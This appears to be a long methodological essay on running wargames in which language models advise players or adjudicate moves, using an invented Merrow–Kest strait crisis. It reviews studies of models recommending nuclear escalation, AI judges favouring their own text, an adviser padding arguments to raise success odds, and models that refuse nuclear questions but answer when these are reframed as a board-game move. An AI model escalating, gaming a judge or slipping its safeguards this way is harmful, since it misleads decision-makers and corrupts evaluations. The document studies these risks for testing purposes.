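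Later games partly support Emery's explanation. Reid Pauly studied 26 games from 1958 to 1972 in the tradition that the social scientists had started, and players used nuclear weapons in only two. Of 77 participants who reported on their emotional involvement, about 65 percent called it extreme or intense. But the reasons players gave for restraint mostly concerned deterrence, practicality and reputation, and seldom morality. Emery replies that the professional language of strategists left no room for moral arguments. That may be so, but then the transcripts can neither confirm nor refute his explanation. Pauly also found that elite players were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than others, which suggests that the results depend on who plays as well as on the game's design.

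Emery's argument is plausible enough to test. Organisers could give all teams the same crisis and the same AI advice, but show some teams the expected deaths as percentages and others a short account of who would die and how. If the second group chose nuclear options less often, that would support the argument much better than two games from the 1950s do.

Designers also need to monitor how much civilian harm the adviser's recommendations would cause. In Drinkall's 90 simulations of conflict between models, a score for the expected civilian casualties of the chosen strikes rose from an average of 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. These were older models, including GPT-4o, and they were playing states rather than advising people. If an adviser drifted in the same way, its recommendations would become harsher as the players got tired.

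### Games reward action

People who have given up a day to play a wargame want something to happen, and a blank order form encourages them to act. Snow Globe's standard question asks players what action they take, which makes waiting seem like a failure to answer. Even in the social scientists' Cold War Game, the referee could ask players who meant to pass to justify their choice, and could discuss reasons for changing their minds. The concern dates back to at least 1964, when *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin) compared escalation in RAND's games with escalation in real crises.

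Goals can also push players towards action. League and Dawson had models play two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. The states avoided war when they set their own agendas, even after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the organisers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether escalation comes from the goals or from the models. The result is still a good reason to check human players' briefings, because "recover the crew" is a very different goal from "recover the crew without a war".

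*Might Wargaming be Another Instance* (2024), a concept paper, recommends giving the two sides irreconcilable goals because high stakes make players concentrate. That is probably true, but players with such goals also have little reason to look for a settlement. Partly overlapping goals seem better for a crisis game. For example, Merrow could want its crew back while Kest wants an end to cable work in disputed waters, which would make a deal difficult but possible.

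Davison's cautious players are evidence that games don't always make people aggressive. Organisers can test for a bias toward acting by including a move in which nothing urgent happens and the experts who reviewed the scenario agree that waiting is best. If most teams act anyway, the organisers should be careful about reading aggression into the other moves. They should also check whether the AI adviser ever lists waiting among its options, because an adviser that always offers three things to do will make the bias worse.

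### Making decisions feel heavier

Incomplete information is the easiest remedy to justify, because real leaders rarely know what their opponents have decided. In the social scientists' game, the referees could pass on part of a secret move, or a false version of it. But with an AI adviser, the teams may not stay equally uncertain. If Merrow's players ask why Kest boarded the cable ship and the model invents a reason, the advised team will wrongly feel better informed than the unadvised one. The organisers should decide beforehand what each side can know, give the model the same information and check its answers for invented facts.

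Interruptions can reproduce some of the disorder of a crisis. A phone call from an ally at minute 12 disrupts a team only slightly if its members are talking, but much more if they are halfway through reading a 1,000-word answer. The same call will therefore tend to disrupt advised teams more. This is a real drawback of long advice, but organisers may mistake it for an effect of the advice's content. To help separate the two, organisers can vary the minute of the call from move to move and record what each team was doing when it came. Cutting the decision window without warning is riskier. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance* cautions that undeclared rule changes discourage players, so organisers should say at the start that windows may shrink.

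Players may take more care if they have to explain their order to a superior, such as a prime minister or a parliamentary committee, played by someone outside the team. But they may also choose whatever is easiest to defend. That could mean following the AI so they can blame it afterwards, or rejecting it because they would be embarrassed to admit that a machine had persuaded them. The superior should ask every team the same questions, whether it decides to act or wait, and give no hint of a preferred answer.

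Emery's argument most directly supports making casualties visible, but doing so may not produce restraint. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong recalls that the first human deaths in the game about thinking machines "really raised the temperature", and that it was a different game afterwards. The dead were Chinese sailors, and China then launched a full-scale missile attack. One game can't show that the deaths caused the attack, but players who see their own sailors die may well want revenge. Showing only one side's dead would also suggest to players that only that side's lives count. Organisers should show both sides' losses in the same detail, and in the same form in every treatment arm.

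Waiting should be an order that players can write on the form, with consequences like any other. Players will soon learn that waiting is safe if nothing bad ever happens to a team that waits, or learn to act first if the organisers always punish waiting with a new attack. The organisers can avoid teaching either lesson by deciding before play what Kest will do if Merrow does nothing, and by basing that decision on Kest's goals rather than on the need for an exciting fourth move.

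### Limits on stressing participants

A wargame can affect people after it ends. Lincoln Bloomfield, who directed the games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared leaving one to waking from "a particularly vivid dream". Organisers should tell players beforehand what they may see, let them leave without giving a reason, and set aside time at the end for them to step out of their roles. An officer whose commander sent her to the game may not feel free to walk out, so speaking privately to a facilitator should be enough to excuse her.

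Some ways of adding stress are also poor research. If organisers kept players awake or humiliated them in front of colleagues, the game would measure the effects of tiredness or shame rather than those of responsibility for a war. Even acceptable stress can spoil a comparison if it makes more players leave one arm than another. If six players leave the games with graphic casualties and none leave the others, that arm loses its most distressed players, and those who remain may look calmer or more willing to use force than the original group would have been. The organisers should report who left and when, and should not replace them in the middle of a game.

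## Selecting and testing the language model that gives advice

Players with twenty minutes to prevent a war can't check much of what an AI adviser tells them, so the organisers have to check the advice before the game. How thoroughly they can check it depends on whether it comes from a model answering live, from answers the organisers recorded earlier, or from a person secretly playing the AI.

### Live, recorded or secretly human

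With a live model, Merrow's foreign minister can ask why the adviser recommended the frigate, object to the answer and ask again. A government would probably use the system this way. But every team then has a different conversation, and even identical questions can produce different advice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, eight models answered each question about a nuclear crisis five times. On average, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others for 24 percent of the questions.

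Suppose the adviser in the strait game recommends the frigate nine times out of ten and seizing a Kestan vessel one time in ten. With 12 advised teams, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one team will be advised to seize a vessel. This variation is acceptable if the organisers want to know what happens when a government installs this system, but it is a nuisance if they want to know how people respond to a particular piece of advice.

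Recorded advice avoids the problem because the model writes its answers before the game, the organisers check them, and every team gets the same text. Recordings are the natural choice when human staff must give the same advice in another treatment arm, or when the advice must contain a planned mistake. However, a recording goes out of date as soon as a team does something unexpected. If Merrow has recalled its frigate, advice on how to protect the frigate will puzzle the players and show them that it was written in advance. Recordings therefore work best in short games, or when all the teams continue from the same frozen history. In longer games, the organisers can record only the opening recommendation and let a live model answer questions about it.

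A hidden person can also type the answers while the players believe they are using an AI, which researchers call a Wizard of Oz study. In 2019, when no language model could have done the job, the US Army War College offered ideas for simulating AI in wargames without any AI. The operator can answer follow-up questions while keeping to a script, and can imitate a system that doesn't exist yet. But someone who types 40 words a minute needs five minutes for a 200-word answer, and players will notice the delay. Because operators understand the game, they may also help a struggling team without meaning to. Having them choose from prepared paragraphs reduces both problems. The organisers must reveal the deception at the debrief. The results show how people treat something they believe to be an AI, regardless of what a real model would have told them.

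Recorded advice seems best for a first experiment on reliance, because every team reads the same text, so differences between teams can't come from differences in the advice. If a government might buy a particular system, the organisers need to test that system live before anyone draws conclusions about it.

### What to fix and record

Whichever source they choose, the organisers should settle the following before the first team arrives and publish it with the results.

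| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are |
| Prompt | The full text of the standing instructions, including any persona |
| Objectives | What the prompt tells the adviser to achieve, and for whom |
| Information access | The documents, maps, search tools and earlier conversation available to the model |
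| Language | The language of the prompt, the visible reasoning and the answer |
| Answer length | The word limit, and how often the model exceeds it |
| Stated confidence | Whether the adviser gives probabilities or only words such as "likely" |

Developers can change a model without changing its name, which makes the version hard to control. League and Dawson recommend keeping one version throughout a study, either with the developer's cooperation or by storing the model locally. A local copy also makes it easier to use classified scenarios, but it may be less capable than the commercial model that officials consult.

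Organisers should control how confident the answers sound, as they do length. If one answer begins "I am 90 percent certain" and another sets out reasons for doubt, players may follow the first because of its tone. Organisers who leave probabilities in the advice should check them on questions that the scenario can answer, such as whether Kest's missiles can reach the frigate.

### Why the adviser is tested alone first

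People are the scarcest resource in this research. A retired ambassador can't come to the strait crisis fresh after playing it once, but a model can be run through it several hundred times in an afternoon. If the adviser contradicts its own map, it is much better to find that out in these test runs, before 216 people have given up a day.

Testing also gives the organisers a record of what the model tends to recommend, which they need to interpret the later results. Suppose that advised teams fire on Kest more often than unadvised ones. If the model recommended firing in most of its answers, the players may have followed its advice, but if it almost never did, the organisers need another explanation, such as the time that the players lost to reading.

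The first well-known tests of this kind had models act as governments. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In each run, one model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, from three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. GPT-4-Base, which had not been further trained on human ratings, was the worst.

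Also in 2024, Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues studied inconsistency in models' free-form decisions during simulated military crises and found that rewording a prompt, or just running it again, could change the decision. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, so the rates are of historical interest. The methods remain more useful, and later researchers have reused Rivera and colleagues' game.

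### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most detailed recent study of models as players is Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash competed in a tournament as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games, which lasted 329 turns altogether.

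Every turn had three steps. The model first wrote an assessment of the situation, its opponent's trustworthiness and the quality of its own judgement. Then it forecast the opponent's next action and stated its confidence. Finally, it chose a public signal and a private action, and explained how the action fitted the forecast. The software fed the text from each step into the next, so the reasoning came before the choice, although this doesn't prove that the reasoning caused it.

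The menu had 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The other ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to destroying the opponent's capital. Each action had a score between −95 and 1,000, which the models didn't see.

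Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Threats against cities gained their full value only after one side had chosen a tactical nuclear strike or worse. Fighting reduced both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. Under these rules, a model that made a concession could expect to lose territory, which may partly explain why no model ever made one.

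Three of the seven scenarios had no deadline before the general limit of 40 turns, and the other four ended after 12 to 20. Some of the scenario text strongly encouraged aggression. In the scenario about a feared first strike, both leaders read, "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a deadline. As the paper acknowledges, some of its greater aggression in the games with a deadline may be due to their different stories.

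### What the percentages count

The tournament is best known for the finding that 95 percent of games involved nuclear weapons. The paper has separate figures for whole games and for each model.

| Threshold | Games in which a player reached it | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Tactical use (450 or more) | 95% | 86% | 64% | 79% |
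| Threat against cities (850 or more) | 76% | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Full nuclear war (1,000) | Not stated | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The 95 percent is 20 of 21 games, counting any game in which either player reached 450 at least once. The exception was presumably GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going above 125. The figures for each model are lower than those for whole games because they count only that model's own 14 appearances, with a game against itself counted twice.

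Calling everything from 450 upwards "use" is slightly misleading, because the range includes two threats, at 850 and 950. A model that threatened cities without first using any nuclear weapon would count as having used a tactical one.

Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more habitual than it was. Six of the 30 options score 450 or more. If two players picked options at random for 11 turns, about the average length of a game with a deadline, at least one of them would reach 450 in 99 percent of games. The models were far from random, and they chose these options less often per turn than random players would. An appendix reports 28 choices at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if every player had also made such a choice on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of roughly 650 choices, or 11 percent. The rate per answer is more useful than the rate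 per game for judging an adviser that players consult every move.

Full nuclear war happened three times, always under a deadline, but a model deliberately chose it only once. That model was Gemini. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose lower-level actions (725 and 950), and the software's random accidents escalated them to full nuclear war.

Accounts also differ on how often nuclear action made the opponent back down. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, gives 25 percent for the use of tactical weapons. In the paper, that figure covers all 268 nuclear-level actions, including those that were only signals. For actions at 450 or above, the main text gives 18 percent and an appendix gives 14 percent, or 4 cases out of 28. The paper doesn't explain why these two figures differ, but all three are low.

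### Three explanations for escalation

League and Dawson expected similar results from their games about a border dispute but didn't get them at first. The first version escalated no further than nuclear demonstrations, and the second didn't reach that point. Nuclear use occurred only in the third version, in which one side, Red, had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

They conclude that a game's objectives may cause escalation. Panda and Reddie had blamed the models' training text, which they think contains plenty about coercion and deterrence and much less about de-escalation. *AI Arms and Influence* places more emphasis on the models themselves. It suggests that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a strong preference for restraint that a deadline could overcome, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

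League and Dawson offer little evidence for their explanation. They refer in one place to a few runs of each version and in another to a "three-run study". Their set-up also differed from the tournament in at least two ways: the models could set their own goals, and they wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered.

The tournament results are evidence that objectives can't be the whole explanation. In the alliance leadership scenario, Claude and Gemini reached 850 within a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed at 125 or below for 40 turns. The rules and stakes were the same, so the difference must have come from the models or from chance. But League and Dawson's second and third versions apparently differed only in Red's objective. Both explanations may well be right, with some models needing less incentive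 to escalate than others.

### Instructions that reduce escalation

If the wording of a prompt can cause escalation, different wording should be able to reduce it. Elbaum and Panter tested this on a version of Mistral 7B, the small model that frustrated players in the CIA's play-test, using the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' game. They scored each action on a scale from −2 (peace talks and similar steps) to 60 (a nuclear attack) and ran each condition ten times.

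| Condition | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation added | Not stated | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | 57% |

The background reading had little effect, but an instruction to think about de-escalation before acting more than halved the score. It also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had averaged 0.08 per country per run, or about six across the ten original runs. The games still became more dangerous over time. By the last day, the score was 11.1 with the original prompt and 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction.

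Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Ten runs per condition with one small model can't support so broad a claim. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved anything, so a government that conceded every point would have scored very well. Lowering the temperature makes a model stick to its most probable answer, which helps if attacks are rare results of random sampling but not if an attack is the most probable answer.

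The study is most useful to game designers as a warning that adding a sentence about de-escalation to the standing instructions in effect gives them a different adviser. Organisers who add such a sentence for safety should say so and check that the model will still recommend force when experts think force is justified.

### Eight models recommend a course of action

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by researchers at CSIS and Scale AI, tests models on a task closer to an adviser's job, recommending what a named state should do. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The escalation scenarios offered five choices: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Filling in different countries and framing sentences turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts,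 and eight models answered each prompt five times.

In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. These rates are shares of single recommendations, so they aren't comparable with the tournament's 95 percent, which is a share of games.

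All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. Organisers would therefore have learned very little about an adviser from a single answer. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency was not a sign of caution.

The country being advised affected the rate more than the framing did. Averaged across the models, the rate was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and about 10 percent when they advised the United States. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect for the other models. Some of the differences between countries may be sensible, because nuclear doctrines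 differ. A quarter of the answers the researchers reviewed for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. An adviser tested on Merrow and Kest may therefore behave differently in a game about real countries.

The researchers also tested whether the answer choices were too narrow by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. In all 14 arms control cases, they proposed conditional cooperation, which a fixed list of options would have hidden. No human experts answered the same questions, so it is unknown whether the models were more or less hawkish than a real staff.

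### The language of the prompt

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* ran its one-sided nuclear game in English, Japanese, French and Brazilian Portuguese, 30 times for each combination of model, language and situation. In the three situations, Alpha, the side with nuclear weapons, was losing badly, level or far ahead. When Alpha was far ahead and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese runs. When the scores were level, it recommended one in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese runs. When Alpha was losing, Sonnet's rate differed little between English (97 percent) and Japanese (90 percent), but Claude Opus 4.6's rate was 90 percent in English and 43 percent in Japanese.

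Other languages were not reliably safer than English. In the level game, Opus never launched in English but launched in 30 percent of Portuguese runs. When Alpha was far ahead, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 percent of runs in English, 13 percent in Japanese, and 100 percent in both French and Portuguese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

A further experiment with Sonnet varied the prompt language and the reasoning language separately, and the reasoning language had the larger effect. An added instruction specified which language the model should reason in. With an English prompt, the model launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80 and 7 percent.

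Without the added sentence, Sonnet had launched in 40 percent of the same English runs, so an apparently harmless instruction to reason in English more than doubled the rate. This is a good reason to record every word of the adviser's prompt. The absolute rates matter much less, because the rules favoured a launch and the prompt said that Alpha's leadership expected a win. Claude Opus translated the prompts, which might have introduced differences in wording, although the effect on Gemini makes this explanation less likely.

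### Separating goals from menus

League and Dawson propose an experiment that would settle part of the argument about escalation. It uses one model version and one scenario, and varies who sets the goals and how the model makes its moves, with two options for each. Existing games suggest the results for three of the four combinations.

| | Moves from a menu | Free-form moves |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers give the goal | Closest to the 21-game tournament: frequent nuclear use | League and Dawson's third version: nuclear use |
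| Model chooses its own goals | Empty | League and Dawson's first two versions: no war |

All four cells need new runs, not just the empty one, because the tournament also used different rules and models. League and Dawson estimate a few hundred runs in total, which could mean 75 per cell.

If nuclear weapons were used in 60 of the 75 games in each cell of the top row and in 10 of 75 in each cell of the bottom row, the assigned goals would be the cause. If the left-hand column had the high numbers instead, the cause would be the menu. If only the top left cell were high, escalation would need both an assigned goal and a menu. If all four were high, neither factor would explain it, and the organisers would have to look at the scenario or try another model. With 75 games per cell, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an overall difference of about 16 percentage points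 between rows or columns. An effect that depended on the combination of goal and menu would have to be about twice as large to have the same chance of being detected.

Menu and free-form moves need to be matched carefully. A menu shows the model on every turn that it has nuclear weapons, so the free-form prompt should list the same forces. Menu choices can be scored automatically, but somebody has to interpret free-form orders. The same people should score the orders from all four cells without knowing which cell each order came from. Otherwise, a difference between menu and free-form moves might only be a difference in scoring.

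It would also be useful to test different assigned goals, such as "resolve the dispute on your terms" and "resolve the dispute without a war." If only the first leads to nuclear use, the content of the goal matters more than the fact that it was assigned.

### Why a player's record doesn't settle how it advises

This experiment's findings would apply to models that play governments, and may not hold for models that advise them. GPT-5.2, for example, behaved very differently across three of these studies. As a player in *AI Arms and Influence*, it reached 450 in only 17 percent of its open-ended games and never deliberately chose full nuclear war. As an adviser in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, it recommended a launch in every English run, even when Alpha was already winning. Also as an adviser, in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, it recommended nuclear use in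 under 2 percent of escalation answers. The studies differed in rules, stakes and wording as well as in role, so they don't show that advising makes a model more or less aggressive. They do show that neither the model's name nor its record in one game reliably predicts what it will advise a president to do.

Advising is also a different task from playing. A player has to choose one action, while an adviser can offer three, explain the risks of each and ask what the president wants. An adviser can do harm without recommending anything violent, for example by leaving out the option of sending a private message through a neutral state. It also has to respond to people, so a model that plays with restraint might still help a determined president plan an attack, and a model that plays aggressively might refuse to discuss one. In the language study, several models refused to answer when asked directly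 about nuclear use, but took part when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game.

A model's forecasts may carry over from playing to advising better than its choices do, because players and advisers both have to predict what the other side will do. In the tournament, GPT-5.2's opponents acted on average 43 points higher than it had predicted, and Gemini's acted 55 points lower. An adviser that predicts too low, as GPT-5.2 did, might tell Merrow that Kest will back down, while one that predicts too high, as Gemini did, might warn of an attack that isn't coming. Organisers can check for either error by asking a candidate adviser to forecast moves in finished games.

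### A test procedure for advisers

The following procedure takes one or two people a few days, apart from the expert ratings.

1. **Set up the adviser exactly as players will use it.** Use the same version, instructions, documents, language and word limit. A test of the bare model won't reveal what the added instructions do.

2. **Write about 20 test situations from the game.** They should cover every planned move and the likeliest branches. Include one in which experts think that waiting is best, one in which they think limited force is justified, and one in which the president's question contains a false assumption.

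3. **Run each situation at least 60 times.** Repetition can't remove a model's biases, but it reveals rare answers. Advice that appears in 5 percent of answers has a 95 percent chance of turning up at least once in 60 runs, but only a 23 percent chance in five. Read the most extreme answers as well as the typical ones.

4. **Change one thing at a time.** Reword the question, reorder the options, swap the countries' names, add a deadline, change the stated goal and translate the prompt. Also ask the model what it would do as president, to see whether its role matters. Changes that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, ought to leave the advice much the same.

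5. **Check that the advice follows the facts of the scenario.** League and Dawson found that France always invaded Russia in 1812 in their Napoleonic games, whatever the state of the game world. If the strait resembles a real place, move a missile battery or reverse who holds the crew, and see whether the recommendation changes.

6. **Hold whole conversations.** Have a tester object to good advice, insist on a bad plan and ask for help carrying it out. Every test conversation should follow the same script, so that the organisers can compare models. Record refusals, invented facts and any point at which the adviser drops a correct warning.

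7. **Ask experts to rate a sample without knowing who wrote it.** Mix the model's answers with papers by human staff in the same format. The experts should look for missing options as well as errors, and rate each recommendation on the escalation ladder.

8. **Apply limits set in advance.** The organisers might reject an adviser that gets the missile range wrong in more than 1 percent of answers, or that ever recommends a nuclear strike in the first move. If a model has good typical answers but a few wild ones, they can record and check its advice instead of using it live.

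9. **Repeat a short version of the test before and after the human games.** If the answers have shifted, the developer may have changed the model, and the first and last teams may not have had the same adviser.

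## Deciding the outcomes of moves

Players judge the AI adviser's recommendations largely by what happens next in the game, which depends on the adjudicator's rulings. Advice to send Merrow's frigate looks reckless if the adjudicator rules that a Kestan shell cripples the ship, but shrewd if the adjudicator rules that the Kestan gunners hold their fire.

### One warning shot, four ways of ruling on it

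Suppose that in the fifth move Merrow's frigate is near the edge of Kest's territorial waters. Kest's team orders a patrol boat to fire one warning shot ahead of the frigate. Merrow's president has told the frigate's captain to stay outside those waters and to defend the ship if Kest attacks. The adjudicator has to decide where the shell lands and whether the captain takes it for an attack.

Under fixed rules, the adjudicator looks up the patrol boat's gun in a table, rolls a die and reads off the result. Every team that gives this order faces the same odds, and players can check the ruling. But the table may have no row for warning shots. If the only row that fits is "gunfire against a ship", the warning counts as an attack, and Kest has reached rung 5 of the escalation ladder without meaning to. In a semi-rigid game, the adjudicator could overrule the table if somebody noticed the problem.

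Experts using their own judgement can consider things that the table leaves out, such as how tired the captain is after a day under Kest's radar. But one expert may think that any captain would recognise a warning shot, while another thinks a frightened captain would shoot back. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes wargame designer Tom Mouat's method for combining such opinions. The experts estimate the odds independently and reveal their estimates at the same time, and a small group uses the median. If three experts put the chance that the captain returns fire at 10, 20 and 70 percent, the group uses 20 percent, whereas the mean would be 33 percent. The organisers also record the spread, because it shows how uncertain the experts were.

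Adjudicators can rule in private or with the players present. If Merrow's president is in the room, she can explain what she meant by "attacks", but Kest's team will hear her.

A computer simulation can calculate how often the shell would land within 50 metres of the frigate, given the range and the state of the sea. But it needs exact positions, which presidents, like the commanders in Global 21, don't normally specify, and a rule for how the captain reacts. If a programmer once decided that ships return fire whenever a shell lands within 500 metres, that decision could lead to a gunfight in every game.

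A language model can read both orders as the players wrote them and rule in seconds. According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, a few seminars there recently used models to speed up adjudication, after earlier games with strict rules and laborious rulings had produced mixed results. But a model's rulings may be biased towards eventful outcomes. Snow Globe's standard instruction is to produce "a cohesive narrative". A shell that lands harmlessly in the sea adds little to a narrative, so the model might instead write that a splinter kills a Merrowan sailor and the frigate sinks the patrol boat. Hogan and Brennen still don't want to eliminate invention, because they think a model has to make things up to run an open-ended game.

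In that last version, Kest ordered a warning and Merrow ordered restraint, but the next bulletin reports a dead sailor and a sunken boat. If Merrow's team then orders an air strike, a researcher may blame the team or its AI adviser for an escalation that the ruling started. The random accidents in *AI Arms and Influence* escalated crises in a similar way.

### The adjudicator as the dominant player

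As Epstein explains, Stephen Downes-Martin calls adjudicators the dominant players in a wargame rather than impartial controllers, because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality that everyone else sees. Downes-Martin, who chaired a Military Operations Research Society working group on the validity of wargames, recommends analysing adjudicators' behaviour just as researchers analyse that of the other players. He also thinks the reasoning behind decisions is a more valuable product of a game than the decisions themselves.

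Adjudicators can have a large influence on a game even if they aren't trying to win. In the third move of the strait game, the adjudicators set the chance that a battery crew would point its radar at the frigate at one in three. If they had set it at one in ten, Merrow would probably have begun the next move in a much calmer crisis. Under fixed rules, whoever wrote the rules has this influence instead.

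Studying adjudicators as players means recording what they knew, what they expected and how they reached each ruling, and checking whether they were harder on one side. In an experiment on AI advice, adjudicators shouldn't know which teams have an adviser. Otherwise, an adjudicator who distrusts language models might give advised teams slightly worse odds on every move, and the organisers would conclude that the advice was bad.

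### How often AI judges contradict themselves

Epstein's preprint, from October 2026, applies wargaming practice to a problem in AI research. Developers often use one model to grade another's work when there is no single correct answer. They usually report which model did the grading but say little about how much freedom it had. Wargame designers have argued since the nineteenth century about how much freedom umpires should have.

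Epstein tested different adjudicators on 378 scripted actions from nine games of an exercise about the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in, keeping the die rolls the same. For each action, a player claims the odds of success and gives arguments for and against. The adjudicator turns these into a target and a modifier, and the action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reaches the target. In one example, the player claimed a 60 percent chance and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the modifier was 2, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could choose its own target, set it at 12 with no modifier, so the action failed.

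Two models then ruled on the same actions again. These are the shares of outcomes that changed:

| Model | When it could adjust the rulebook's figures | When it set the target itself |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than running the same model twice, and nine games are too few to confirm that gap. Epstein therefore advises choosing the method before the model. In the invented design, 72 teams play three moves each, so adjudicators would make at least 216 rulings on Merrow's orders. If Epstein's rates applied, a second run would change about 6 to 13 outcomes under the stricter method and 29 to 34 under the freer one.

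Organisers could easily miss changes like these to outcomes. A panel of four models from different developers disagreed with the rulebook on 40 outcomes, but the total number of successes rose by only 8 because the changes went in both directions. None of the models answered "not sure" in 1,511 rulings, although they had that option. Wide disagreement among them didn't predict which outcomes would differ from the rulebook's.

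Some of the exercise's conclusions were much more robust than others. One depended on 15 rulings, and its count changed whichever judge ruled again. Another depended on 190 rulings and failed in only one game, in one repeat. A wargame's finding that "AI advice led to war" may likewise depend on a few rulings about warning shots, and the organisers can count those rulings in the log.

Epstein's test measures consistency and can't show which rulings were right, because no human experts ruled on the same actions. A rulebook can be consistent and still wrong, like the table that counts every warning shot as an attack. Epstein also tested his own organisation's exercise, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

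Another weakness of the rulebook in the test is that an AI adviser could improve its team's chance of success by supplying more arguments, even poor ones. The rulebook adds a point for each argument in favour of an action and subtracts one for each argument against, up to three points either way. Each point is usually worth five percentage points on a 20-sided die, so three more arguments in favour could raise the chance of success by 15 percentage points.

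Epstein proposes that studies with AI judges publish an adjudication statement. It would give the method, the exact model and settings, the instructions, the agreement between judges, the judge's share of the final result and any human audit. It would also report how many rulings each conclusion depends on and how often the judge contradicts itself. Most of these items would be just as useful in studies with human adjudicators.

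### When the adviser also judges

Organisers can detect inconsistent rulings by repeating them. But if the same model advises and adjudicates, it may be consistently wrong in both roles, and repeating the rulings won't reveal this.

Suppose the adviser believes that Kestan patrol boats back off from larger ships 80 percent of the time, and therefore recommends that Merrow's frigate confront one. Three-quarters of the advised teams do so, compared with a quarter of the unadvised teams. The others negotiate, which every adjudicator expects to work 60 percent of the time. The teams' success then depends on who adjudicates:

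| Adjudicator | Chance that the patrol boat backs off | Advised teams that succeed | Unadvised teams that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the adviser | 80% | 75% | 65% |
| Someone with a different view of Kest | 40% | 45% | 55% |

The advice appears to help by 10 percentage points under the first adjudicator and to harm by 10 points under the second, although the players made the same decisions. Nobody knows which view of Kest is correct, but the first comparison was bound to favour the adviser. Using two copies of the model in separate conversations wouldn't fix this, because they have the same training and are likely to make the same assumptions.

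The model may also favour its own writing. Epstein cites research by Panickssery and colleagues, who found in 2024 that AI judges prefer their own text, and that the preference is stronger when they are better at recognising it. Players who paste the adviser's paragraphs into their orders could benefit from this. The advantage would be smaller if someone rewrote every order in the same plain format. Epstein's experiment doesn't measure the problem, because its players followed a script.

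The same concern applies to automatic scoring in general. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026), which presents a benchmark for generated military plans, acknowledges that its quality score and wargame check may reward plans that experts would reject.

### Matlin's demand for a safety case

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, sees a danger in letting a model's words determine both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the game. He names five failure modes. This table illustrates one plausible reading of each with an example from the strait game.

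| Failure mode | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A ministry that already wants to send the frigate presents a favourable game as independent support |
| Adjudication opacity | The model rules that the captain returned fire, and nobody can establish why |
| Role collapse | The adjudicating model starts writing Kest's orders as well as ruling on them |
| Escalation through adjudication | A ruling turns a warning shot into a death, and Merrow retaliates |
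| Failure of strategic imagination | No ruling ever allows the private message to produce a settlement, because the model considers only familiar outcomes |

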